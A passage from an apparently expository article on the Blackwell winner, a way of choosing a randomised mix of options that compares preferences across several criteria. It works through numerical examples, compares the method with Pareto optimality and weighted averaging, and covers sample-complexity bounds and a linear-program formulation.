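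There may be more than one winner. In the two-object example from Blackwell's games, a mixture that gives object 1 probability p guarantees p/2 on the first criterion and (1 − p)/2 on the second. If the target is at least 0.2 on each, every mixture with p from 0.4 to 0.6 is a winner. Exceeding the target does not make a mixture rank higher under the definition. When S is convex, any mixture of two winners is also a winner, because its score vectors lie between theirs and so cannot be farther from S than the worse of the two.

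Convexity also means that π has to be checked against only the d individual objects, because if it does well enough against each of them, it does well enough against every mixture. Its score vector against a mixture is the weighted average of its score vectors against the individual objects, and an average of points is never farther from a convex set than the farthest of those points.

This can fail for a target that is not convex. Suppose the chooser accepts any score vector with at least one half on at least one of the two criteria. Object A scores (0.6, 0.1) against B, (0.1, 0.6) against C and (0.5, 0.5) against itself, all of which are acceptable. But it scores (0.35, 0.35) against a coin flip between B and C, which is not acceptable. Bhatia and colleagues restrict their results on learning and computation to convex targets.

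### One criterion

With a single criterion and S = [1/2, 1], the distance is the amount by which a score falls below one half. A von Neumann winner scores at least one half against everything, so its distance is zero. Any mixture with distance zero is also a von Neumann winner, so the two concepts coincide. Where a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only Blackwell winner. With several criteria and a target of one half on each, an object that beats every rival on all of them is likewise the only Blackwell winner.

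A lower target gives a different answer even on a single criterion. In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, C's worst result was 0.4, against B. Someone content with S = [0.4, 1] can therefore choose C without randomising.

### Asking for one half on every criterion

The closest analogue of the von Neumann winner uses the box target of one half on every criterion and measures distance by the largest shortfall. The definition then becomes much simpler. A mixture's distance from the target is one half minus its lowest score, so the Blackwell winner solves

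max over π of min over i and j of p(π, i; j),

where i runs over the objects and j over the criteria. In other words, it makes the lowest of its d × k scores as high as possible, and a linear program can find it. This is an ordinary zero-sum game against a critic who names an object and a criterion together.

Raising all the thresholds equally does not change the winner, as *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out in adapting the concept to language models. Any mixture scores exactly one half against itself, so on each criterion it must score one half or less against at least one object. If every threshold is t, and t is at least one half, the distance of every mixture is therefore t minus its lowest score. Changing t within this range changes every distance by the same amount, so the order of the mixtures stays the same. For example, a threshold of 0.9 on every criterion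 gives the same winner as a threshold of 0.5. The argument fails below one half, because distances stop at zero and more mixtures may become winners.

The best lowest score, which we can call the guarantee, is at most one half, because a comparator can copy the mixture. It is also at least 1/(2k), which we can show by choosing with equal probability among von Neumann winners for the k criteria, one for each. On each criterion, this combined mixture uses that criterion's own winner with probability 1/k, and that winner wins at least half the time. The mixture therefore scores at least 1/(2k), even if it loses all its other comparisons.

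Both limits occur. The guarantee is one half exactly when some mixture is a von Neumann winner on every criterion at once. It is 1/(2k) if there are k objects and each is certain to beat all the others on its own criterion. Against object j on criterion j, a mixture scores only when it draws j itself, which counts as a tie, so its score is half the probability it gives to j. At least one of the k objects has a probability of 1/k or less, so the mixture's lowest score is at most 1/(2k). The two-object example has this form, with a guarantee of 1/4. With five criteria the guarantee can fall to 0.1.

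Having few objects also limits how low the guarantee can fall. An even mixture of d objects draws the comparator itself with probability 1/d, and an object scores 1/2 against itself, so the mixture always scores at least 1/(2d), however many criteria there are. With two cars, the guarantee is at least 1/4 even with a hundred criteria.

These limits show how demanding the driving example's targets are. With two criteria, a box that requires 0.25 on each is achievable whatever the preferences are, but one that requires 0.4 may not be. In the two-object example, the best mixture misses the 0.4 box by 0.15. It misses the set with the total by 0.05, because its lower score is 0.25 and that set requires 0.3.

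The Blackwell winner is immune to clones, as the von Neumann winner is on a single criterion, because a duplicated object has the same scores as the original against everything. This argument works for every target set and every norm. Dudík and colleagues valued the von Neumann winner for this immunity.

If distance is the largest shortfall, a questionnaire can ask about comfort twice in slightly different words without changing the winner, because the largest shortfall stays the same. If distance is the sum of the shortfalls, comfort counts twice, and the winner may shift towards comfortable cars. This is a practical reason to use the largest shortfall, since criteria such as safety and caution overlap and nobody can say exactly how many separate questions they contain.

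### Two cycles at once

The next example, unlike the two-object one, has a cycle on both criteria. Criterion 1 uses the earlier cycle: A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6, and C beats A with 0.7. Criterion 2 has a cycle in the same direction, but with probabilities of 0.6 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C, and 0.7 for C over A.

Each criterion has a single von Neumann winner. For criterion 1 it is (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), as before. For criterion 2 it is (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), which gives A the most weight because B beats C heavily and only A beats B. The two winners differ, so no mixture can guarantee one half on both criteria.

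With the target of one half on each criterion and the largest-shortfall distance, the Blackwell winner is (22/49, 14/49, 13/49), or roughly 45, 29 and 27 per cent. Its scores are:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion 1** | 0.439 | 0.653 | 0.439 |
| **Criterion 2** | 0.524 | 0.439 | 0.524 |

The lowest score is 21.5/49, or about 0.439, and it occurs three times. To check that no mixture does better, take a weighted average of the three scores that are tied for lowest, with weight 13/49 on criterion 1 against A, 22/49 on criterion 1 against C, and 14/49 on criterion 2 against B. Each object then has the same average:

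- A: (13 × 0.5 + 22 × 0.3 + 14 × 0.6) / 49 = 21.5 / 49
- B: (13 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.6 + 14 × 0.5) / 49 = 21.5 / 49
- C: (13 × 0.7 + 22 × 0.5 + 14 × 0.1) / 49 = 21.5 / 49

Every mixture of A, B and C must have this average too, so none can raise all three scores above 21.5/49.

An obvious alternative is to average the two preference matrices with equal weights and take the von Neumann winner of the result, which is (5/14, 4/14, 5/14). On the averaged matrix it scores exactly one half against every object. On criterion 2 alone, however, it wins only 39 per cent of the time against B, and the average hides this behind a score of 61 per cent against B on criterion 1. The lowest scores of the candidates compare as follows:

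| Mixture of A, B and C | Lowest on criterion 1 | Lowest on criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner on criterion 1: (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) | 0.500 | 0.286 |
| Winner on criterion 2: (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) | 0.414 | 0.500 |
| Winner on the average: (5/14, 4/14, 5/14) | 0.457 | 0.393 |
| Equal probabilities: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| Blackwell winner: (22/49, 14/49, 13/49) | 0.439 | 0.439 |

By this standard the winner on the average does worse than equal probabilities, and also worse than ignoring criterion 1 altogether.

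A shortfall arises exactly when the criteria have no von Neumann winner in common, whether or not the preferences are cyclic. Suppose that on criterion 1 A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, and that on criterion 2 all three results are reversed. Although every pair has opposite winners on the two criteria, the mixture with equal probabilities scores one half against every object on both, because each object wins one contest and loses another by the same margin. In the earlier example, which did have a shortfall, every pair had the same winner on both criteria and only the margins differed.

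### The objection that the target is arbitrary

The definition leaves much to whoever chooses the target S, which worried reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Bhatia and colleagues' paper in 2020. One of the four reviewers called the method ad hoc because the target is fixed in advance, and asked for a comparison with Pareto-optimal solutions, the usual approach when objectives conflict. Two others asked how anyone would choose the target or learn it from users.

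Bhatia and colleagues replied that Pareto optimality narrows the field but, unlike a target set, gives no way to choose among the remaining options. They added that target sets go back to Blackwell and are the natural step from games with a single payoff to games with several. The critical reviewer kept the original score, doubting that a predefined linear combination of criteria could resolve a conflict between them. That description does not fit the concept very well, since a box target is not a linear combination. The complaint that there is no general guidance on choosing the parameters is harder to answer. The overall verdict was favourable, and the meta-reviewer mainly urged Bhatia and colleagues to strengthen the empirical part. They had promised to add a comparison with Pareto-optimal sets, but the conference paper does not contain one.

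The comparison largely supports their reply. *On two solution concepts in a class of multicriteria games* (Puerto and Perea, 2014) describes a standard version of Pareto optimality for games with vector payoffs. Each mixture is judged by its worst result on each criterion, and the opposing strategy that produces that result can differ between criteria. A mixture is Pareto-optimal if no other mixture has worst results that are at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Puerto and Perea note that critics of multicriteria games complain mainly that the solutions are usually not unique, which makes them hard to apply.

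The example with two cycles shows how large the set can be. Its Pareto-optimal mixtures are all those on the straight line between the two single-criterion winners, from (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) to (4/7, 2/7, 1/7). They all give B a probability of 2/7 and differ only in how they divide the rest between A and C. As probability shifts from C to A, the worst score on criterion 1 drops from 0.5 to 0.414, while the worst score on criterion 2 rises from 0.286 to 0.5. Each loss of 0.01 on criterion 1 brings a gain of 0.025 on criterion 2. Pareto optimality does not single out one of these mixtures, but the target of one half on each criterion selects the one where the two worst scores are equal.

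The connection holds more generally for box targets with the largest-shortfall distance. If there is only one Blackwell winner, it must be Pareto-optimal, because any mixture with worst scores at least as good on every criterion would also be a winner. Conversely, every Pareto-optimal mixture is a Blackwell winner for the box whose thresholds are that mixture's own worst scores. Choosing a box therefore amounts to choosing a point on the trade-off, unless the target is undemanding. If the chooser asks for only 0.4 on both criteria in the example, equal probabilities win, although (22/49, 14/49, 13/49) guarantees more on each.

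In their reply the researchers went further and stated that, for any preference tensor, some target set makes the Blackwell winners coincide with the whole Pareto-optimal set. With Pareto optimality defined by worst scores, this cannot be true in general if the target must be convex. Suppose car A is comfortable, car B is fast and car C is a compromise. On comfort, A always beats B and beats C 60 per cent of the time, while C beats B 90 per cent of the time. On speed, the percentages are the same with A and B swapped. The worst scores on comfort and speed are (0.5, 0) for A, (0, 0.5) for B and (0.4, 0.4) for C, so all three cars are Pareto-optimal. An even mixture of A and B is not, because its worst scores are (0.25, 0.25) and C does better on both. But a convex target that makes A and B winners also makes every mixture of them a winner. With a target of one half on each criterion, the Blackwell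 winner is C, which is not the best car on either criterion.

### Who chooses the target

The winner can be quite sensitive to the thresholds once they differ. In the example with two cycles, raising the threshold on criterion 1 from 0.5 to 0.6 while keeping criterion 2 at 0.5 moves the Blackwell winner from (22/49, 14/49, 13/49) to (15/49, 14/49, 20/49). A change of 0.1 in one threshold therefore shifts a seventh of the probability from A to C. The worst score rises to 0.467 on criterion 1 and drops to 0.367 on criterion 2. When no mixture can meet both thresholds at once, as here, only the difference between the thresholds affects the winner. A designer who thinks of the thresholds as minimum standards may not expect this.

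Bhatia and colleagues leave the choice of target to the designer and warn that a wrong one "could lead to incorrect inferences and unexpected behavior in the real world." In their reply to the reviewers, they said this arrangement suits tasks such as medical diagnosis, where experts have to judge the trade-offs anyway. They accepted that other applications would do better with a target obtained from the users, and left how to obtain it to future work.

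*Projection Optimization* (2025) derives the target set from a formula, for training language models on several objectives at once. It uses reward scores for each objective in place of win rates. The designer picks a rule for combining the rewards into one number, from a family that includes the weighted average, and sets a threshold for that number. The target set contains every reward vector whose combined number reaches the threshold, and training reduces the distance to that set. At one extreme of the family, only the lowest reward counts, and the target set becomes a box with the same minimum for every objective. The formula makes the choice of target easier to state and to compare across problems, but the designer still has to pick the rule, the weights and the threshold.

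## Why no scalar utility or weighting can replace it

A designer who finds it hard to choose a target set may prefer to reduce the criteria to one number instead. Most studies that train language models on several objectives do this, according to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026). The designer could give each object a utility, weight the criteria, or merge each pair's scores into one preference matrix by a more complicated rule. None of these methods can always reproduce the Blackwell winner, and the example of two objects with opposite strengths proves this for each. Object 1 always beats object 2 on the first criterion and always loses to it on the second. With a target of one half on both criteria and the largest-shortfall distance, the only Blackwell winner is an even mixture of the two objects.

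### A utility for each object

Suppose each object i has a utility u(i), and a mixture π is valued at its expected utility, Σ π(i) u(i). This is an average, so it cannot exceed the highest utility of any object. A mixture reaches that maximum only if every object it might draw has the highest utility, and then each of those objects is just as good alone. So no utility function can make a mixture of two or more objects the only best choice.

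Even with one criterion, no utility singles out the von Neumann winner of the earlier cycle of A, B and C.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a similar case to criticise expected utility as a guide to social decisions. Epstein and Segal recount it in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992). A government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. Giving it to either person is equally good, so under expected utility, tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first person outright. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. Replacing the people with criteria turns this into the two-object example, where object 1 gives everything to the first criterion, object 2 gives everything to the second, and the even mixture gives half to each.

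Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, trace the conflict to the premise that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however chance turns out, which they call State Dominance. A common reply is that "getting the good after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "getting the good", which makes the preference for a draw consistent with expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but they point out that it leaves open exactly how to redescribe the outcomes. In the driving example, the same policy would need one utility when a coin selects it and another when the designer does, so the utility would no longer be defined on objects alone.

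In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to collect reward, whether a scalar reward is enough depends on what it has to reproduce. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that if only the best policy matters, any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward. For a single choice, giving one object utility 1 and the rest 0 is enough. This does not help with the even mixture, which has to randomise.

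Skalse and Abate mainly study the stricter requirement that the reward rank all policies correctly. They prove that this is possible only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Ranking policies by their lowest reward does not qualify, unless the same reward is the lowest for every policy.

### A weight for each criterion

The usual way to combine several preference matrices is to choose weights w(j) that sum to 1, compute

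P(i, i′; w) = Σ w(j) P(i, i′; j),

and take the von Neumann winner of the result. This is more flexible than assigning utilities, because the weighted matrix can contain a cycle and its winner can be a mixture. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give an example in which 100 delegates with equal weights vote on four budget proposals. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The winner gives these three proposals probabilities of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

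Bhatia and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that every weighting is a special case of the Blackwell winner. For given weights, let the target set be the half-space of score vectors r with

Σ w(j) r(j) ≥ 1/2.

The von Neumann winner of the weighted matrix has a weighted score of at least one half against every comparator. Its score vectors therefore all lie in the target, so its distance is zero under any norm and it is a Blackwell winner. Conversely, because this mixture has distance zero, every Blackwell winner for this target must also have distance zero. Its weighted score is then at least one half against every comparator, so it is a von Neumann winner of the weighted matrix.

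With equal weights on comfort and speed, the half-space contains the vector (1, 0), so a designer who uses these weights accepts a car that wins every comparison on comfort and loses every comparison on speed.

The second part of the proposition shows that some Blackwell winners do not come from any weighting. In the two-object example, object 1 beats object 2 with probability 1 on the first criterion and 0 on the second. If the first criterion has weight w, object 1 beats object 2 with probability w in the weighted matrix.

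| Weight on the first criterion | Von Neumann winner of the weighted matrix |
|---|---|
| above 1/2 | object 1 alone |
| below 1/2 | object 2 alone |
| exactly 1/2 | every mixture, including each object alone |

The even mixture is the only Blackwell winner. Choosing it is consistent with equal weights, but so is choosing object 1 alone, which has the same weighted score. Object 1 alone scores 0 against object 2 on the second criterion, while the even mixture never scores below 1/4 on any criterion. A designer could break the tie by choosing the mixture with the highest minimum score, but that would be using the Blackwell winner's own rule.

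The tie would also rarely hold in real data. Suppose object 1 wins 98 of a hundred comparisons on the first criterion and 3 of a hundred on the second. With equal weights, its average win rate is 50.5 per cent, so the weighted winner is object 1 with certainty. The Blackwell winner gives object 1 a probability of about 50.5 per cent.

A formula from Zhang and colleagues helps to explain why fixed weights fail. For a box target with the same threshold t on every criterion, where t is at least one half, they write the largest shortfall as

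t − min over w of Σ w(j) p(π, π′; j),

with the maximum over comparators π′ taken outside. The Blackwell winner therefore does involve weights, but a critic sets them after seeing both the mixture and the comparator. In the two-object example, the critic puts all the weight on the first criterion when the comparator is object 1, and all of it on the second when the comparator is object 2. A designer who fixes the weights in advance has to use the same ones against both.

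Proposition 1 differs from a more familiar objection, repeated in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), that linear weighting misses Pareto-optimal options where the frontier of possible results curves inwards. Suppose that against the car now on sale, car A scores (0.9, 0.1), car B scores (0.1, 0.9) and car C scores (0.4, 0.4). No car is better than C on both criteria, but no weighting selects C, because its weighted score is always 0.4 and either A or B always has at least 0.5. If the designer can randomise, though, there is little reason to want C, since a coin flip between A and B scores (0.5, 0.5) against the same rival. Randomising therefore answers the familiar objection when the comparator is fixed, whereas the problem in Proposition 1 arises because the comparator can change.

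### One merged preference matrix

A designer could also combine the criteria with a non-linear rule before looking for a winner. For example, an object might win if it leads on more criteria, or speed might count only when comfort is nearly equal. Asking people which object they prefer overall has the same effect, since each person then combines the criteria themselves.

Bhatia and colleagues state their proposition only for weighted averages, but their example also rules out all these methods. A preference matrix for two objects has one free number, the probability m that object 1 beats object 2. Whatever rule produces m, the von Neumann winner is object 1 if m > 1/2, object 2 if m < 1/2, and any mixture of the two if m = 1/2. A rule that treats both criteria alike must give m = 1/2, because swapping the criteria in this example has the same effect as swapping the objects.

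One way around this is to add the mixture to the list as a separate option, like policy R in the driving example. But there are infinitely many possible mixtures, so the designer would need to know in advance which ones to show people.

The proof also depends on the merged table being a preference matrix, in which opposite entries sum to 1. If the designer drops that requirement and records the lower of each pair's two scores, each object in the two-object example gets 1/2 against itself and 0 against the other. The even mixture then has the best guarantee, 1/4, and is the right answer. The method also finds the Blackwell winner in the earlier example with two cycles.

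Merging the criteria into one table by keeping the lower score for each pair fails when objects make up for each other's weaknesses. Let A and B tie on both criteria, and let A score (0.9, 0.3) against C while B scores (0.3, 0.9). An even mixture of A and B scores (0.6, 0.6) against C and one half against A and B, so it meets the target. The merged table lists 0.3 against C for both A and B, so its best mixture gives C a probability of one third, and that mixture's lowest score on a single criterion is about 0.37. The mixture is worse because the merged table takes the lower score before averaging, while the Blackwell winner averages first.

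### When a weighting gives the right answer

Weighting sometimes works, even though the two-object example proves that it can fail. In the example with two cycles, weights of 2/7 on criterion 1 and 5/7 on criterion 2 reproduce the Blackwell winner exactly. In the weighted matrix, A's margin over B is 1.3/7, B's over C is 2.2/7, and C's over A is 1.4/7. By the earlier rule for a cycle of three, these margins give (22/49, 14/49, 13/49).

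A designer probably could not have found that weight without first solving the problem. Equal weights, as shown earlier, give a different mixture with a worse guarantee. The critic's weights don't work either. To keep any mixture from beating the Blackwell winner's lowest score of 0.439, the critic names criterion 1 with total probability 5/7. A designer who used 5/7 as the weight on criterion 1 would get (13/49, 14/49, 22/49), whose lowest score is about 0.35. The right weight also changes with the target. Raising the threshold on criterion 1 from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the right weight from 2/7 (about 0.29) to 13/21 (about 0.62).

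Even with the right weight, the weighted matrix does not show a shortfall. Its von Neumann winner guarantees one half, as with any preference matrix, so the designer has to return to the separate criteria to find the lowest score, 0.439.

The Blackwell winner still minimises a single number, the distance v(π), so finding it is ordinary scalar optimisation. In the two-object example, if p is the probability of object 1, the distance is 1/2 for either object alone and falls in a straight line to 1/4 at p = 1/2. Bhatia and colleagues prove that v is convex for every convex target set when they measure distance with a norm from the standard family that includes the largest shortfall and the sum of shortfalls. Unlike expected utility, v is not linear, so the distance of a mixture need not be the average of its objects' distances.

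*Divide and Learn* (2026) describes Chebyshev scalarization, a similar function used in multi-objective optimisation, which scores an option by its largest weighted gap from an ideal point. The Blackwell winner for a box target also depends on the largest gap, but the gap is measured against the worst comparator.

### The case for weighting

Weighted sums are popular mostly because they are simple, as *GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes for reinforcement learning. They also make the trade-off explicit. If comfort has twice the weight of speed, it takes two points of speed to make up for one lost point of comfort, and people can argue about whether that is right. When one object beats all the others in the weighted matrix, that object is the answer, so engineers can test it and customers can know what they are getting.

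Weighting also does less harm when the criteria rarely conflict. A mixture that is a von Neumann winner on every criterion is also a von Neumann winner under every weighting. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which searches for better versions of the software that turns a language model into an agent, found little conflict between its objectives. On one benchmark, two versions were Pareto-optimal in early rounds, but by the last round a single version was best on both objectives.

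The main theoretical argument for linear weights comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 considered how to combine the preferences of several people. If criteria take the place of people, the argument has three premises:

- Preferences on each criterion follow expected utility.
- Overall preferences follow expected utility too.
- If two mixtures are equally good on every criterion, they are equally good overall.

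By the last premise, overall utility depends only on the utilities for the separate criteria. If a fair coin chooses between two mixtures, the utility on each criterion is the average of its values for the two mixtures, and so is overall utility. With a biased coin, the same is true of weighted averages. The function that combines the criteria must therefore preserve averages, so it must be a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) lists several later proofs and adds another. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) cautions that the theorem assumes agreed probabilities, but that assumption holds here because the designer sets the probabilities of the draw.

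The Blackwell winner is compatible with the last premise, since mixtures with the same scores against every comparator have the same distance. It does not need the first, because preferences on a criterion may be cyclic. In the two-object example, the first premise holds and only the second fails. The even mixture is strictly better than either object even though the objects are equally good, which is impossible under expected utility.

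Brandl and Brandt's result is a stronger argument for weighting because it allows cycles. They consider voters who report only which object they prefer in each pair, and look for a rule that respects unanimous preferences and ranks any group of options without regard to options outside it. With at least five objects and a sufficiently rich range of possible preferences, the rule must add up the voters' preference matrices with positive weights. If all voters count equally, the best choice is the von Neumann winner of the majority matrix. The result can be applied to criteria with win rates such as 0.7 by counting each judge's verdict on each criterion as a separate vote.

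Ranking mixtures by their distance from the target violates two of the conditions. Brandl and Brandt require overall preferences to be convex, which implies that a mixture preferred to both object 1 and object 2 is also preferred to any mixture of them. The ranking places the even mixture of the two objects above both, so convexity would require that mixture to be better than itself. The ranking also depends on outside options. In the single-criterion cycle, C ranks above B because C's worst result is 0.4 and B's is 0.1. Without A, B ranks above C because it beats C directly.

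Whether these are good reasons to prefer weighting depends partly on what the criteria represent. If each criterion stands for a group of users, Diamond's argument about fair chances supports the even mixture. If the criteria are the comfort and speed of one person's ride, fairness does not apply to them, and the case for mixing must depend on protection against the worst comparator. That protection applies only before the draw. Epstein and Segal discuss Harsanyi's related objection that anyone who prefers a coin toss should want to toss again once the coin lands. In the two-object example, object 1 has a distance of 1/2 once selected, while a new toss has a distance of 1/4, so a designer who recalculates will never settle on an object. Epstein and Segal reply that the first toss has already given both sides their chance, and that a consistent chooser takes this into account and accepts the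 result.

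## Learning and computing the winner from noisy comparisons

The examples so far used exact win probabilities. A designer who collects preferences gets only a limited number of individual answers, such as one passenger's opinion that car A was more comfortable than car B, and has to work out the Blackwell winner from those.

### Random questions and the measure of error

Bhatia and colleagues study the simplest way of collecting answers. Each question asks a judge to compare two objects on one criterion, all drawn at random with equal chances. The judge says that object i beats object i′ on criterion j with probability P(i, i′; j), independently of earlier answers. Each answer is one sample, and n is the number of samples. With five cars and five criteria, there are ten pairs of cars and so 50 different questions.

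A mixture computed from such data will rarely be exactly the Blackwell winner, so the designer needs a measure of how wrong it is. One could compare its probabilities with those of the true winner. Bhatia and colleagues use the excess distance instead:

v(π̂) − v(π\*),

where π̂ is the computed mixture, π\* is a true Blackwell winner, and v is the distance from the target against the worst comparator, calculated with the true win probabilities.

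They do this because a slight change in the data can change the winner completely. Suppose there is one criterion and A beats B with probability 0.51, so the winner is A. If the estimate from the data is 0.49, the computed winner is B. It takes about 10,000 comparisons to tell a win rate of 0.51 from one of 0.50 with reasonable confidence. Yet B wins 49 per cent of its comparisons with A, so choosing B gives an excess distance of only 0.01.

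The same holds for zero-sum games in general. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee*, point out that a strategy can do nearly as well as an optimal one without being close to one, although any strategy close to an optimal one always does nearly as well. *Pure Exploration with Infinite Answers* (2025) treats learning a noisy game as a problem with infinitely many correct answers, because any pair of strategies within ε of equilibrium counts as correct.

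### The plug-in method

In the plug-in method, the designer first estimates each entry of the preference tensor as the share of wins among the answers to the corresponding question, and sets the opposite entry so that the two sum to 1. The designer then computes the Blackwell winner of the estimated tensor as if it were exact.

A short argument shows that small errors in the entries do little harm. Let the distance be the largest shortfall, let e be the largest error in any entry, and let v̂(π) be the distance of a mixture π under the estimated tensor.

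- A mixture's score against an object is a weighted average of entries, so the estimated score is off by at most e on every criterion.
- Moving a score vector by at most e on every criterion changes its distance from the target by at most e.
- This holds for each comparator, so it also holds for the comparator that makes the distance largest. For every mixture, v and v̂ therefore differ by at most e.

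It follows that

v(π̂) ≤ v̂(π̂) + e ≤ v̂(π\*) + e ≤ v(π\*) + 2e.

The middle step holds because π̂ minimises v̂, and the other two hold because v and v̂ differ by at most e. The excess distance is therefore at most twice the largest estimation error. Dudík and colleagues had proved the same kind of bound for the von Neumann winner. In the example of A and B, e is 0.02, so the bound is 0.04, four times the actual excess of 0.01.

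The bound does not depend on the target set, so a designer can collect the data once and try several convex targets, even ones chosen after seeing the answers, and the same guarantee covers all of them. This partly answers the complaint that the target has to be fixed in advance, because the designer doesn't need it until it is time to compute the winner.

The number of samples follows from the size of e. There are d(d − 1)/2 × k questions, so each gets a little more than 2n/(d²k) answers on average. The average of N yes-or-no answers has a typical error of at most 1/(2√N), so a typical entry is off by something like √(d²k/n). The largest of many errors is somewhat bigger than a typical one, which adds a logarithm. Bhatia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

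v(π̂) − v(π\*) ≤ c √( (d²k/n) log(cdk/δ) ),

where c is a constant that is the same for every problem. Apart from constants and logarithms, an excess of at most ε therefore takes about d²k/ε² samples. Doubling the number of objects quadruples this figure, while doubling the number of criteria only doubles it.

For five objects, five criteria and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 125/0.01 = 12,500, but it omits constants that matter. Suppose every question gets the same number of answers, and the designer wants 95 per cent confidence that every entry is within 0.05 of the truth, which keeps the excess below 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then requires about 1,520 answers to each of the 50 questions, or 76,000 in all. If each participant answers every question once, the study needs 1,520 participants. These numbers are for the worst case, and the actual excess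 will often be much smaller.

If the distance is the sum of the shortfalls, the estimate rises to d²k³/ε², or 312,500 in the same example. Errors on k criteria can add up to k times the largest one, and because the sample size grows with 1/ε², this multiplies the estimate by k². Part of the increase arises only because ε now limits the total excess across all criteria. A total excess of 0.1 spread evenly over five criteria is 0.02 on each. If an excess of 0.1 on each criterion, or 0.5 in total, is acceptable, the estimate is again 12,500.

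### How much better another method could do

No method using the same random answers improves much on the plug-in method in the worst case. Bhatia and colleagues prove this for the target of one half on every criterion and the largest-shortfall distance, with at least four objects and two criteria. For any method, there is a preference tensor on which its expected excess is at least a constant times √(d²k/n), which matches the plug-in method's upper bound up to a logarithmic factor.

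Their proof uses two problems that are hard to tell apart but call for different mixtures. Both consist of pairs of objects, as in the earlier extension of the two-object example, but with milder conflicts. In every pair but the first, one object beats the other with probability 1/2 + γ on the first criterion and 1/2 − γ on the second. The problems differ only in the first pair. In one problem, its objects tie on both criteria. In the other, the two criteria favor opposite objects, as in the remaining pairs, but by a margin of only γ/d.

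If the first pair ties, object 1 ties with every other object and meets the target, and putting any probability on the later pairs creates a shortfall. If the first pair has the small margin, no mixture meets the target, and the best one gives the first pair a total probability of 2d/(3d − 2). With ten objects, that is 71 per cent, with the rest spread over the other eight. A learner who cannot tell which problem it faces will have an excess of order γ/d in at least one of them.

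Only the answers about the first pair can reveal the difference, and they make up a fraction of order 1/(d²k) of the data for each criterion. With so few answers, no method can reliably detect a margin much below √(d²k/n). Setting γ/d at about that level gives the lower bound.

This construction also explains why the theorem holds only if n is at least of order d⁴k. The margin γ has to be about d times √(d²k/n), and it cannot exceed one half because a win probability cannot exceed 1. The lower bound therefore applies only when ε is below roughly 1/d. For five objects, this includes ε = 0.1. For 100 objects, it covers only excesses of about 0.01 or less, so the theorem does not rule out finding a rough answer for a long list with far fewer than d²k/ε² samples. Bhatia and colleagues call relaxing the condition an open problem.

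The lower bound also extends to other convex targets with flat faces, provided that a conflict between two of the criteria makes the target harder to reach. This extension holds only when n is large enough, and how large depends on the target.

Some preference matrices need far fewer samples than the worst case. Bhatia and colleagues give a family with a single criterion and an odd number of objects arranged in a circle. Each object loses to the half of the others that come next in the circle with probability 0.75, and beats the rest with the same probability. With three objects, this is a noisy version of rock, paper, scissors. The only von Neumann winner gives every object the same probability, and the plug-in method finds it with about d/ε² samples instead of d²/ε².

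The saving comes from averaging. The even mixture's score against any rival is the average of d entries, nearly all from separate sets of answers, so their errors partly cancel. If the winner were a single object, its score against a rival would depend on one entry, with no other errors to offset its own. For 101 objects the saving is a factor of about 100, but the result holds only when n exceeds a threshold that depends on the matrix. Bhatia and colleagues analyze one criterion in detail and remark that the analysis extends to several criteria when the target has flat faces and the distance is the largest shortfall.

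### The linear program and the enlarged game

The second step of the plug-in method, finding the winner of a given tensor, is easy for the target of one half on every criterion with the largest-shortfall distance. The linear program mentioned earlier, a problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear, is:

maximise t, subject to

- Σ π(i) P(i, i′; j) ≥ t for every comparator i′ and every criterion j,
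- Σ π(i) = 1, and π(i) ≥ 0 for every object i.

The value of t at the solution is the guarantee. Five objects and five criteria give six variables and 25 constraints on scores, which is a very small problem for ordinary software. If each criterion has its own threshold b(j), the designer replaces t in the constraints with b(j) − u and minimizes u subject to u ≥ 0.

The same program solves the zero-sum game against a critic who names a comparator and a criterion together. The chooser has d moves and the critic has dk. For the two objects with opposite strengths, the chooser's win probabilities in this enlarged game are:

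| | object 1, first criterion | object 2, first criterion | object 1, second criterion | object 2, second criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Object 1** | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Object 2** | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies again because the payoff is a single number and each player has finitely many moves, so the chooser can guarantee as much by moving first as by moving second. This seems at first to contradict the earlier result that, with the same two objects, a chooser does better by moving second.

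In the vector game, a critic who moves first announces one mixture of rivals for all the criteria, and the chooser can tie by copying it. In the enlarged game, the critic can match each criterion with a different rival. If the critic names object 1 with the first criterion half the time and object 2 with the second criterion the other half, both of the chooser's objects score 1/4 on average. Knowing this plan in advance doesn't help the chooser, who can name only objects and so can't copy it. Because the two players no longer have the same moves, the value of the game can be below one half.

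Solving the program also produces the critic's best mixture, which proves that the chooser cannot do better. In the example with two cycles, its weights are 13/49, 22/49 and 14/49, the same ones used to check the winner.

### Iterative methods for other targets

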